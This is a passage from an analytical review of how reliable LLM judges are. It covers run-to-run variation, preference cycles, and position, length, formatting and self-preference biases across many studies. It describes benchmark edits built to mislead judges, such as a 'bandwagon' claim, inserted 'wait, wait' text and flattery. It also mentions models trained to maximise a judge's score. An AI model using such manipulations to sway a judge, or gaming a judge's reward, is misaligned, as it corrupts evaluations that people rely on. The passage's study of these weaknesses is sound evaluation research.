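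*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured the share of runs whose verdict differed from the most common one. The study used 29 questions in ten categories, each with one answer from GPT-4o mini and one from GPT-4o. Two small OpenAI judges, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, compared each pair 50 times at temperature 1. They also scored each answer 50 times on its own.

On average, 13.6% of the pairwise verdicts on a question differed from the most common one. The median across questions was only 4% for GPT-4o mini and 6% for GPT-4.1 mini, but each judge exceeded 20% on 8 of the 29 questions. Verdicts on knowledge and role-play questions rarely changed, while the rate reached 39% for GPT-4o mini on coding and 32% for GPT-4.1 mini on reasoning. These differences between categories could be due to chance, since each category had only two to four questions.

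The 13.6% probably overstates how much verdicts vary on identical input. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so a judge that favours whichever answer comes first would seem inconsistent even if it always gave the same verdict for the same order. The answers were also deliberately close in quality, which makes the test harder than many real comparisons.

At temperature 0, the figure fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to the provider's servers, but the shuffled order could also have contributed.

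Norman and colleagues tested repeatability for 17 of their 21 judges, with three to five runs per item at temperature 0. Mean repeatability was 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench. One table labels these figures Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, but they look like the plain share of pairs of runs that agree. For example, 2.1% of Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts on MT-Bench differed from the majority. With three runs per item, one dissenting verdict makes two of the three pairs disagree, so the share of pairs that disagree should be twice the share of dissenting verdicts, or 4.2%. That leaves 95.8% of pairs in agreement, which matches the reported repeatability of 0.958.

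Ayyagari ran four judges on Google Cloud ten times at temperature 0, always with the answers in the same order, and measured disagreement between pairs of runs. Both benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, compare answers with those of a fixed reference model. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did not finish AlpacaEval 2.

| Study | Judges | Temperature | Runs that differ from the most common verdict | Pairs of runs that disagree |
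|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yagubyan | 2 | 1 | 13.6% | not reported |
| Yagubyan | 2 | 0 | 5.4% | not reported |
| Norman and colleagues, MT-Bench | 17 | 0 | 3.1% | 5.6% |
| Norman and colleagues, JudgeBench | 17 | 0 | 5.0% | 8.7% |
| Ayyagari, Arena-Hard | 4 | 0 | not reported | 0.1% to 5.2% |
| Ayyagari, AlpacaEval 2 | 3 | 0 | not reported | 0.2% to 9.7% |

Temperature seems to explain most of the gap between Yagubyan's 13.6% and Norman and colleagues' figures. Both studies tested GPT-4o mini. At temperature 0, 2.8% of its verdicts differed from the most common one in Yagubyan's test, compared with 2.5% on MT-Bench and 6.1% on JudgeBench in Norman and colleagues' study. Norman and colleagues also cite two earlier studies, including Haldar and Hockenmaier's *Rating Roulette* (2025), as finding that judges repeat their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% at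 temperature 1.

Some judges are more repeatable than others, even at temperature 0. In Ayyagari's study, two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on only 0.13% of Arena-Hard comparisons, while two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed on 4.9%. Gemini's verdict changed at least once in ten runs on 12.5% of comparisons, and on those, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Only one run differed from the other nine in about a quarter of these cases, so most were not isolated glitches. All these rates may be too low, because the platform may sometimes have returned a stored verdict instead of running the judge again.

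Scores for single answers also vary. In Yagubyan's study, repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 on a ten-point scale, while the average scores of the two competing answers differed by only 0.2 to 0.4. One score for each answer is therefore weak evidence of which is better. Yagubyan also calculates that noise made up 45% of the variance in scores, but this share depends on how much the answers differ. Here their scores were close together, averaging a little over 9. If their average scores had varied with a standard deviation of two points, the same noise would have made up only 8% of the variance. However, scores often bunch near the top of the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found this in a test of 12 judges, whose scores also changed between runs.

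### Transitivity

A judge that gives the same verdicts on every run can still be inconsistent across comparisons. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it should also prefer A to C, a property called transitivity. If it prefers C to A instead, the three verdicts form a cycle, and no ranking of A, B and C is consistent with all of them.

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, looked for cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. They used 30 news articles from SummEval with eight summaries each, which gives 56 groups of three summaries per article. When the judges compared summaries for coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of these groups formed a cycle, but 33% to 50% of the articles had at least one. On fluency, that share reached 67% for one judge.

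The two sets of figures are compatible because each article has 56 groups that could form a cycle. Llama 3.1 70B had cycles in 0.8% of 1,680 groups (30 × 56), or about 13. These were spread over ten articles, a third of the total, so most of those articles had just one. If each group had an independent 0.8% chance of forming a cycle, the expected share of articles with at least one would be 1 − 0.992⁵⁶, or 36%. The last column below gives the same calculation for the other judges. It is approximate because groups from the same article share some verdicts.

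| Judge | Groups that form a cycle | Articles with a cycle | Articles expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8% | 33% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.4% | 47% | 55% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.2% | 50% | 71% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% | 50% | 90% |

Gupta and Kumar argue that cycles are concentrated in a minority of difficult articles. This fits Mistral Small, whose cycles affected far fewer articles than chance would predict, but not Llama, whose cycles affected about as many as chance would predict. In Mistral Small's worst article, 17 of the 56 groups of three summaries formed a cycle. Coin flips would produce 14 on average, and the maximum for eight summaries is 20.

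A low cycle rate is also weak evidence that the ranking is right. About 96% of Mistral Small's groups had no cycles, but its overall ranking of the eight summarisation systems for coherence had a correlation of only 0.07 with the human ranking. It ordered 15 of the 28 pairs of systems as people did, when chance would give 14. Eight systems are a small sample, but on the same systems Llama's correlation was 0.57 and GPT-4o mini's was 0.71.

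Gupta and Kumar also had the judges score each summary from 1 to 5 and calculated how wide a range around each score had to be to contain the human score at least 90% of the time. The range covered about three of the five possible scores for relevance but nearly all five for fluency and factual consistency, so on those two the judge's score was almost useless for predicting the human one.

They suggest that a wide range can indicate that a summary is hard to judge, since different judges often had wide ranges for the same summaries. However, their method adds the same margin to all of a judge's scores on a criterion, so a range is narrower only when the end of the scale cuts it off. With a margin of two points, a score of 3 gives a range of 1 to 5, and a score of 5 gives 3 to 5. Two judges may therefore have wide ranges for the same summaries because they scored those summaries similarly.

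### Testing judges without human labels

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a test called Sage that checks only whether a judge's verdicts are consistent with one another. It has 650 questions with six answers each, or 15 pairs of answers per question. The judge sees each pair in both orders and so gives 30 verdicts per question. Sage reports two measures:

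- **Intra-pair instability** is the share of pairs on which the two verdicts conflict, for example because the judge picks the first answer both times.
- **Weak total order violation** is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed.

In the easy version, the six answers come from models of very different ability. In the hard version, they all come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is similar to a developer using a judge to pick the best of several attempts by one model.

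Thirteen models were tested at their default temperatures. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent, with conflicting verdicts on 7% of pairs in the easy version and 25% in the hard one. The rates were 14% and 44% for GPT-5-Chat, and 22% and 57% for Llama 3.1 8B. The paper's abstract states that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were inconsistent in "nearly a quarter of difficult cases", but its results support this only for Gemini. These rates reflect both the effect of swapping the answers and random variation between runs, so they can't be compared directly with the repeatability figures above.

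The second measure, weak total order violation, adds little to the first. Every conflicting pair needs at least one changed verdict. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Pro had conflicts on an average of 3.75 of the 15 pairs and a weak total order violation of 4.08, so contradictions between different pairs required only about 0.3 further changes per question. Most of the inconsistency that Sage found therefore came from conflicting verdicts on the same two answers rather than from cycles.

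Feng and colleagues suspect that judges change their criteria from one pair to the next, so they had a model write one rubric per question and apply it to every pair. Conflicts within pairs fell by 16% and weak total order violations by 11%, which suggests that shifting criteria explain part of the problem but not most of it.

They also compared each judge's pairwise verdicts with the scores it gave the same answers one at a time. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two methods agreed on 69% of pairs in the easy version and 33% in the hard one. Agreement was higher for GPT-5-Chat, at 78% and 42%, even though its pairwise verdicts were less consistent. So a judge's preference can depend on whether it compares the answers or scores them separately.

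Sage cannot show that a judge is right. Reversing all of a perfect judge's verdicts would make every one wrong, but they would still fit a single ranking, so both measures would remain at zero. A judge that always prefers the longer answer also scores zero, as does one that calls every pair a tie. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that logical contradictions give only a lower bound on the number of errors.

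Among the thirteen models tested, the more consistent judges also tended to be more accurate. The rank correlation between conflicts within pairs and errors was 0.80 on one human-labelled benchmark and 0.89 on another. Sage may therefore be a cheap way to screen out poor judges, since a full run with an inexpensive model costs less than $7. But a strong correlation is easier to obtain when models differ greatly in ability, and it does not show that any particular consistent judge is accurate.

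Feng and colleagues also gave a sample of 50 questions to 20 graduate-level raters, whose verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33% of hard ones. The paper presents this as evidence that people struggle to keep their preferences consistent, but different people saw the two orders of each pair, so the figures measure disagreement between people rather than one person's consistency. They do not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose rate was 25% on the hard version, is more consistent than an individual human rater.

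### Repeatable but wrong

Norman and colleagues call it a "consistency–bias paradox" when a judge has repeatability above 0.95 and position bias above 0.10. They measured position bias as how far the share of comparisons won by the first answer was from one half. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability on MT-Bench, at 0.992, and the worst position bias of all 21 judges, at 0.192. Swapping the order of the answers changed 19% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 37% on JudgeBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash also met both conditions, with repeatability of 0.988 and position bias of 0.125.

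Repeating a question in the same order exposes only random error, so this is less of a paradox than the name suggests. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) found an even clearer gap between repeatability and sensitivity to answer order in four small open models. None of the judges changed a verdict when they repeated 100 comparisons in the same order, but each changed between 19 and 47 verdicts when the answers were swapped.

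High repeatability was compatible with both good and bad judging, so Norman and colleagues go too far when they write that the most reproducible judges are "among the least valid". Gemini 3.1 Pro had the third-highest repeatability on MT-Bench, at 0.977, with low position bias and the highest kappa on that benchmark. Somewhat lower repeatability did not rule out good judging either. Minimax M2.7 had the lowest repeatability, at 0.888, but the fifth-highest kappa of the 21 judges on JudgeBench.

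When each question has one correct verdict and two runs of a judge disagree, at least one run is wrong, so the judge's average error rate must be at least half its rate of disagreement. The true error rate can be far higher than this minimum. On JudgeBench, two runs of Qwen 3 8B disagreed on 2.1% of items, which implies an error rate of at least 1%, but its verdicts differed from the benchmark's correct answers about 35% of the time. Majority voting over repeated runs can reduce the errors that make runs disagree.

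## Sensitivity to features that should not matter

A judge can repeat its verdicts perfectly and still base them on something other than the quality of the answers. Under the second premise, agreement with people reflects that quality. If this is true, a verdict should stay the same when only other features change, such as the order of the answers or the spacing between paragraphs.

Researchers test for this sensitivity by changing one irrelevant feature while trying to keep the quality of the answers fixed. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) call a judge biased when such changes systematically shift its verdicts. They distinguish bias from ordinary error. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 has made an error, but the error reflects bias only if an irrelevant feature, such as neat headings, caused it.

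Judges sometimes change their verdicts between identical runs, so an edit doesn't cause every change that follows it. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), an early test of a dozen biases, allowed for this by reporting how often each judge's verdict stayed the same after the researchers introduced a bias and how often it stayed the same on a plain repeat. If these rates are 85% and 95%, the bias accounts for about 10 of the 15 points lost and random variation for the other 5.

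### Position

Researchers isolate position bias by showing a judge each pair of answers in both orders. Most of the judges that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2023 favoured the first answer, and Norman and colleagues cite later studies in which swapping the order changed 25% to 50% of verdicts.

Norman and colleagues' own figures from 2026 are mostly lower. On MT-Bench, swapping the answers changed an average of 10% of verdicts across 17 judges, ranging from 3.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 18.9% for Qwen 3 8B. Their position bias score, which measures how strongly a judge favours one position overall, ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B across all 21 judges. Scores could vary widely even within a model family, with Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.125. The researchers had predicted that three reasoning models would all score below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, while GPT-5.4 scored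 0.083 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.094. However, the researchers had suppressed the models' reasoning, which may have removed its benefit.

A judge with low position bias can still be sensitive to order. Suppose swapping the answers changes its verdict on 20 of 100 pairs. If it picks whichever answer comes first in ten of those pairs and whichever comes second in the other ten, the two positions win equally often, so its position bias is zero even though its flip rate is 20%. Minimax M2.7 came close to this pattern, with a position bias of 0.020 and a flip rate of 18.1%.

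Some of those flips are probably random. Two runs of Minimax M2.7 with the answers in the same order disagreed on about 11% of pairs, so swapping the answers may have added only about seven points to its flip rate. Two such runs of Qwen 3 8B disagreed on less than 1% of pairs, so almost all of its 18.9% flip rate came from the order. Although the two judges have similar flip rates, taking a majority vote over repeated runs would help with much of Minimax's inconsistency but hardly any of Qwen's.

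The paper's figures for position bias and flip rate are inconsistent if position bias means the distance between the first answer's share of wins and one half. For a judge that always names a winner, that distance can't exceed half the flip rate. The limit for Qwen 3 8B is therefore about 0.095, but the paper reports a bias of 0.192. The reported figure may instead be the difference between the two positions' win rates, which is twice as large, or ties may have distorted it. In the first case, nearly all of Qwen 3 8B's flips favoured the same position.

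Order mattered more on JudgeBench, whose items have objectively correct answers, with an average flip rate of 17%. Llama 3.3 70B's flip rate rose from 7.7% to 25.3%, and GPT-4o mini's rose from 12.7% to 38%. But the rate fell to about 2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two judges with the highest kappas on that benchmark. This suggests that position decides the verdict mainly when a judge can't tell which answer is better.

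Zhou and colleagues also found that Qwen 3 8B was very sensitive to the order of the answers. When the better answer came first, the judge picked it in 86% of pairs. When they moved the better answer to second place, 46% of those correct verdicts became wrong.

### Length

Norman and colleagues measured verbosity bias as the correlation between two answers' difference in length and the judge's verdict. It was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. With 2,391 comparisons, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction, so none of these values differs meaningfully from zero. They contrast these results with studies from around 2023, in which length and style explained 20% to 40% of the variance in verdicts, and recommend that users no longer treat verbosity bias as a leading concern under standard pairwise rubrics.

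That recommendation goes further than the evidence, because the correlation doesn't control for quality. Suppose the shorter answer is better in 60 of 100 pairs and the longer one in 40. A judge makes only ten errors, each time picking the longer answer when the shorter one is better. It therefore picks the longer answer in 50 pairs and the shorter one in 50, so its verdicts appear unrelated to length even though length may have caused all ten errors.

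Even a perfect judge will show a positive correlation between length and verdict if longer answers really are better in most pairs. Norman and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one rubric and one measure, and do not claim that verbosity bias has disappeared elsewhere.

Tests that alter the answers can avoid this problem. In Zheng and colleagues' test with padded lists, for example, the extra text added no information, so preferring the padded version was clearly a mistake.

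In a more elaborate version of this approach, Zhou and colleagues started with pairs of answers for which people had chosen the better one. They instructed Gemini 2.0 Flash to shorten the better answer, lengthen the worse one and change as little else as possible. Of the pairs that each judge had originally got right, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 11% wrong after the edits, o4-mini 31% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 66%.

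These results are consistent with the near-zero correlations, because a judge can pass Norman and colleagues' test and still fail Zhou and colleagues'. Norman and colleagues measured whether longer answers won more often in ordinary pairs, while Zhou and colleagues tested whether extra length could reverse a judge's preference. The second test matters more when someone has a reason to write long answers, such as when a developer trains a model to maximise a judge's score.

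In the rewriting test, shortening a good answer may remove something useful, and the judge would then be right to change its verdict. To prevent this, Zhou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the edited answers and kept only the pairs in which it still preferred the answer people had chosen, which were 291 of 500. This probably removed many pairs whose quality had changed, but it also removed pairs in which length had misled Gemini 2.5 Pro itself. The remaining pairs may therefore make judges look less biased than they are.

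### Twelve biases in one benchmark

Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, covers twelve features, including length, invented references, attractive formatting, a confident tone and flattery of the user. Some of the benchmark's edits change only the text around the two answers. One adds a statement that most people prefer the worse answer (the "bandwagon" test), and another inserts "wait, wait, wait...let me think about it" between the answers, so that the second looks like a correction of the first.

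The researchers tested 18 judges. Eleven write out a verdict, and seven are reward models, which return only a numerical score and are often used to train other models. The researchers mainly measured the share of originally correct verdicts that became wrong after the edit. The table shows this share for six judges. Its last column gives the change in overall accuracy, which depends on how many verdicts went from correct to wrong and how many went from wrong to correct.

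| Judge | Length | Formatting | Position | Bandwagon | All twelve | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 9.6% | 19.5% | 10.2% | −2.1 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% | 7.9% | 15.1% | 11.8% | −4.9 points |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 9.1% | 8.8% | 12.3% | −4.5 points |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 12.2% | 25.4% | 22.6% | 12.4% | −2.2 points |
| Qwen 3 8B | 41.2% | 22.4% | 45.8% | 21.7% | 22.2% | −10.3 points |
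| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 52.8% | 43.6% | 35.2% | −21.5 points |

The better judges look very different in the two overall columns. After the edits, 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts turned wrong, but 291 of its wrong verdicts turned correct. The 10.2% figure counts only the first group. Random variation alone should produce two groups of about equal size, so the difference between them is better evidence of bias than the 10.2% figure. For Claude, this difference is statistically significant but comes to only 2.1 points of accuracy.

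Neither column is a precise measure of bias. The main column includes random changes in verdict, because Zhou and colleagues ran no repeat test to measure them. The change in accuracy probably understates the problem, because Gemini 2.5 Pro's screening kept edited pairs in which a strong judge still found the better answer. The differences between features are more informative. Adding needless specific detail changed only 1.7% of Claude's correct verdicts to wrong ones, so random variation is unlikely to explain much of the 22.1% for formatting.

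The test for gender and race bias is hard to interpret. The researchers put a statement such as "I am a woman" before the better answer, and o4-mini then changed 19% of its correct verdicts in the gender test and 26% in the race test. But such a statement is out of place in most answers, especially from a chatbot, so a judge could reasonably mark the answer down whatever identity the statement names. An equally irrelevant sentence that didn't mention identity would have been a useful comparison.

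Good performance on ordinary answers did not guarantee resistance to these edits. Two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B agreed with human preferences almost equally often on the original pairs, 83.1% and 83.0% of the time. After the edits, the first got 23.3% of its originally correct verdicts wrong and the second 11.4%.

Zhou and colleagues also trained judges on examples of these biases. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of correct verdicts that turned wrong fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. But the trained judge was more accurate on the edited pairs (77.4%) than on the original ones (72.1%), and a judge that ignored irrelevant features should do about equally well on both. The screening may have made the edited pairs easier, but the model may also have learned to treat length or polish as a sign of a bad answer, which would be the opposite bias.

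### Layout and wording

The Judge Reliability Harness, software from Dev and colleagues at RAND, includes three edits that change only an answer's layout. They alter the blank lines between paragraphs, the spaces within lines and the indentation. Other edits paraphrase the answer, or make it longer or shorter without changing its factual content. The harness also submits unchanged answers repeatedly to see how much a judge's scores vary.

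GPT-4o mini made the edits and, in most cases, Gemini 3 Pro checked them. The four judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, with Claude Opus 4.5 in place of Sonnet on one benchmark. Three of the four benchmarks include layout tests. PERSUADE consists of school pupils' essays, which the judges scored from 1 to 6. HarmBench and FORTRESS consist of answers to dangerous requests, which the judges mostly labelled with a yes or no. (The fourth, AgentHarm, covers AI agents and uses different tests.)

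Dev and colleagues conclude that format changes reduce reliability more than wording changes do. But the harness counts how often a judge's score for an edited answer matches the expected score, without comparing it to the judge's score for the original. Suppose an essay's expected score is 4. A judge that gives it a 3 both before and after someone adds blank lines fails the layout test even though the layout had no effect, while a judge that passes may have done so only because the blank lines changed its score from 3 to 4.

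The harness therefore needs a baseline, but the paper does not give a separate one. The best substitute is the repeat test, which uses the same scoring but leaves the answers unchanged. The table shows the share of scores that matched the expected score, averaged over the four judges.

| Test | Student essays | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged answer, repeated | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
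| First layout edit | 35.0% | 61.7% | 72.5% |
| Second layout edit | 52.5% | 55.0% | 82.5% |
| Third layout edit | 40.0% | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer version | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Shorter version | 47.5% | not reported | 72.5% |

On the essays, match rates were low after layout edits mostly because the judges seldom gave the expected score, even without edits. They matched it 37.5% of the time on unchanged essays, and more often than that after two of the three layout edits. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing lowered the match rate by 26 points and a longer version lowered it by 18, while no layout edit lowered it by more than 11. Layout edits did the most harm only on HarmBench, where they left match rates 7 to 18 points below the repeat test.

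The size of the errors on the essays gives the claim a little more support. The judges' scores differed from the expected score by an average of 0.83 points on unchanged essays and 1.3 points after the first layout edit. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error rose from 0.4 to 1.3. But after the other two layout edits, the average error across judges was smaller than on unchanged essays, at 0.5 and 0.68 points. Extra spaces are unlikely to make a judge more accurate, so differences of this size may well be noise.

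The samples are too small to settle the matter. Dev and colleagues sampled ten essays, and if a judge matches the expected score on four of them, the 95% confidence interval (Wilson) for its match rate is 17% to 69%. Pooling the four judges' results narrows the interval less than four separate samples would, because all four judges scored the same ten essays. The number of HarmBench items is unclear, since ten items could not produce scores such as 53.3%.

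The claim that layout does the most harm therefore rests on one benchmark out of three. Dev and colleagues also suggest that typing errors are more likely to disrupt judges than changes of meaning, but none of their layout edits introduced a typing error. The FORTRESS result for paraphrases also calls for caution, because GPT-4o mini might have toned down a harmful answer while paraphrasing it, which would justify a new label. However, a human reviewer accepted all the edits.

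JudgeBiasBench offers better evidence that appearance can matter, but it tested formatting that makes an answer look more polished, such as headings and bold type, rather than extra blank lines. Its edits added this formatting to the worse answer and removed it from the better one. This could sway a judge much as it might sway a reader. An effect from blank lines would be harder to explain because they don't make an answer more appealing.

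### Rating scales

A user who asks an LLM judge for a score must choose a scale. If the choice didn't matter, an answer that gets 4 out of 5 would get about 8 out of 10 and 80 out of 100.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the grading scale affects a judge's scores, using six judges and 5,497 items from six benchmarks. Each judge scored every item on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with fractions allowed. The researchers converted the scores to a common range and calculated an intraclass correlation, which is 1 if every item's three scores are identical and approaches 0 if they vary as much as scores for different items do.

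The average correlation was 0.958 on MoralChoice, which tests moral judgments, but only 0.740 on the chat answers of MT-Bench. Across judges, the MT-Bench correlation ranged from 0.868 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.479 for Mistral 7B.

Some of this inconsistency probably comes from random sampling rather than the change of scale. The judges ran at temperature 1, where scores vary between runs even on the same scale, and the comparison includes no repeated runs on a single scale to measure that variation.

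The correlation also falls when all the items have similar scores, for the same reason that weighted kappa does. The judges' combined score was slightly closer to the human score on MT-Bench than on STS-B, a set of sentence pairs that raters score for similarity of meaning. The average gap was 8.5% of the 0-to-5 scale on MT-Bench and 10.2% on STS-B. Yet the correlation between human and LLM scores was only 0.517 on MT-Bench, compared with 0.905 on STS-B.

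Li, Zhao and colleagues had twelve graduate students score 150 of the items on all three scales to find the one on which LLMs agree best with humans. Agreement between the average human score and the average LLM score was 0.853 on the 0 to 5 scale, 0.805 on 0 to 10 and 0.840 on 0 to 100. They conclude that 0 to 5 is the best choice overall.

The differences are small, and oddly, the middle scale did worst overall. It did best on MT-Bench, but on only 25 items. When the researchers ran Llama 3.3 70B at a temperature of 0.1 instead of 1, its agreement with people was almost the same on all three scales, between 0.747 and 0.760. The study is a good reason not to compare scores from different scales, but a weaker reason to prefer 0 to 5 everywhere.

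### Self-preference

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that some judges favoured certain models more than people did, and suggested that judges might favour their own answers. A high win rate for a judge's own answers doesn't prove favouritism, because those answers may be better. A strong model that picks its own answer over a weak model's 90% of the time may be right every time. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the scores a judge gives its own answers with separate "gold" judgments of the same answers, rather than with the scores it gives other models.

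*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes legitimate self-preference, where the judge's own answer is better than the competing one, from harmful self-preference, where it is worse. It reports that much of the self-preference of capable models was legitimate. Stronger models gave the worse answer less often, but when they did, they were more likely than weaker models to prefer it.

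Suppose a judge's own answer is better on 70 of 100 questions. The judge correctly picks its own answer on 66 of those and wrongly picks it on 10 of the other 30. It picks itself 76 times, just six more than it should, because its four errors against itself offset four of the ten in its favour.

Even those ten errors may have nothing to do with authorship. A judge that answers a question badly often can't identify the right answer, so it may also fail to recognise a bad answer from another model. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this with a control in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They took the questions on which a judge's answer was worse than a reference model's, and replaced the judge's answer with one from another model that was also worse than the reference. If the judge in the example picks these replacements on 9 of the 30 questions, only one of its ten errors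 suggests self-preference.

The researchers applied the control to judges and datasets from four earlier studies, covering 37,448 comparisons. Only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, and about half of the experiments no longer showed a statistically significant effect. GPT-4 showed the opposite tendency on one set of news summaries, where it was 23 percentage points less likely to choose the worse summary if it had written that summary itself than if another model had.

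Some of the larger models showed a stronger effect than the average. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer with an average probability of 62% when that answer was wrong. This was 19 points higher than for other models' wrong answers, so almost a third of the measured effect remained. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, the remaining effect was about zero for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, 5 points for the 7B model and 12 points for the 32B.

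The control is imperfect because two answers can both be worse than the reference without being equally bad. If a large model's wrong answers are closer to correct than other models' wrong answers, some of its remaining preference for its own answers may be justified. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and got similar but less precise results. For open-ended tasks, other LLM judges decided which answer was worse, so their errors could affect the findings. Most of the models tested are also now old.

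The two studies differ on whether reasoning reduces self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that judges showed less harmful self-preference when they wrote out a long chain of reasoning before giving a verdict. Roytburg and colleagues found that, with the control in place, the effect was inconsistent and reasoning seemed to increase self-preference in Qwen models.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a medical study, compared the rank each judge gave its own answers with the rank a panel of outside judges gave the same answers. Every judge ranked its own answers more favourably than the panel did. This included Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments, so a simple count of wins would have suggested that it had no self-preference.

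Hiding the names of the models removed only about 8% of the bias in that study. Judges also favoured answers from other models in their family about as much as their own. Both findings suggest that a judge can favour an answer without identifying its author, possibly because the writing style is familiar. Shared beliefs could have the same effect. For example, a model that has learned the wrong dose of a drug may recommend that dose and later mark the recommendation correct.

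The cause makes little difference to someone choosing a chatbot, because models from the judge's family gain an advantage either way. It matters more when choosing a remedy. If the judge and the chatbot share a false belief, removing names or changing the style would not help, but a judge from another family might not share that belief.

### Whether people have the same biases

Defenders of LLM judges can reply that people are also swayed by length, confidence and presentation. Testing this claim requires giving people and LLMs the same altered answers, and few studies have done so.

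*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises two comparisons of people with LLM judges. One found weaknesses that included overlooking misinformation and being swayed by authority and attractive formatting. The other found that LLM judges penalised answers for phrases that express uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but", while people did not, so at least one of these biases is not simply copied from people. A judge with this bias would give a chatbot a lower score for being honest about what it doesn't know.

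Li, Zhao and colleagues compared human and LLM panels more broadly in their study of scales, although they didn't manipulate any irrelevant feature. For the 0 to 5 scale, they calculated the reliability of each panel's average score from how closely its members agreed. The two panels were about equally reliable on sentence similarity and toxicity. On MT-Bench, reliability was 0.899 for people and 0.632 for LLMs, and on SummEval it was 0.930 for people and 0.573 for LLMs.

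Part of this gap exists because the human panel had twelve members and the LLM panel only six, and averages over more raters are more reliable. By the standard formula, six people would have reached about 0.82 on MT-Bench and 0.87 on SummEval, still well above the LLMs. The students seem to have agreed more than the six models did on a standard for open-ended writing. That standard could still include shared biases, and twelve graduate students may share tastes that other people lack.

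The study compares scales only for LLMs, so it can't show whether people are more consistent than LLMs when the scale changes. Dev and colleagues' harness also doesn't include people who scored the same essays before and after the layout edits. For most of the biases in this section, these studies don't show whether a typical human rater would do better or worse than a good LLM judge.

Even strong evidence of human bias would not justify the second premise, because a bias that people and a judge share raises their agreement without making either better at recognising quality. Detecting a shared bias requires answers whose relative quality is known in advance.

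## Telling better answers from worse ones

A judge can ignore length, layout and order and still fail to recognise quality. The second premise, that agreement reflects quality, therefore also requires the judge's verdict to favour the better answer.

How hard it is to tell a better answer from a worse one depends on the answers. Suppose a user asks at what temperature water boils on the summit of Everest. The correct figure is about 70 °C. If one answer gives that figure and the other is off topic, the choice is easy. If both give the right figure and one explains air pressure slightly better, the choice is close. If one gives the right figure in five words and the other reaches 85 °C through a tidy, confident calculation, the wrong answer looks better. A judge can have high average accuracy simply because most of its comparisons are easy.

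### Easy contrasts

LLM judges handle large differences in quality well. *Magis-Bench* (2026) tests language models on 74 questions from Brazilian examinations for judicial posts, using four frontier models as judges. All four gave near-perfect scores to answers whose writer had seen the official marking rubric. This shows that they can recognise an answer that meets the criteria they are given, but not that they can tell two middling answers apart.

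Dev and colleagues ran a similar test on school essays. They had GPT-4o mini write versions meant to deserve each score from 1 to 6. The four judges' scores correlated with the intended ones at 0.90 to 0.96 and were off by a quarter to half a point on average. But the software kept only essays that another LLM confirmed were at the intended level, which favours LLM judges.

LLM judges can become less reliable at picking the better answer as the difference in quality narrows. For *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) wrote ten tasks with five requirements each and paired answers that met different numbers of them. Llama 3.1 8B chose the better answer every time when the answers differed by five requirements, but only 61% of the time when they differed by one. Two larger Qwen models chose correctly 94% and 100% of the time at that smallest difference. The test covers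 only ten artificial tasks, but the requirements leave no doubt about which answer is better.

### Answers that look good but are wrong

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, built a benchmark of pairs in which one answer is objectively correct and the other contains an error. They started with difficult questions that have known answers or automatic checks, and proceeded as follows:

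1. GPT-4o answers each question several times.
2. A program marks every attempt as right or wrong. GPT-4o mini marks them too, and the researchers drop any attempt on which the two disagree, since the program sometimes rejects a correct answer for its format.
3. The researchers discard questions that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong.
4. For the remaining questions, they pair a right attempt with a wrong one.

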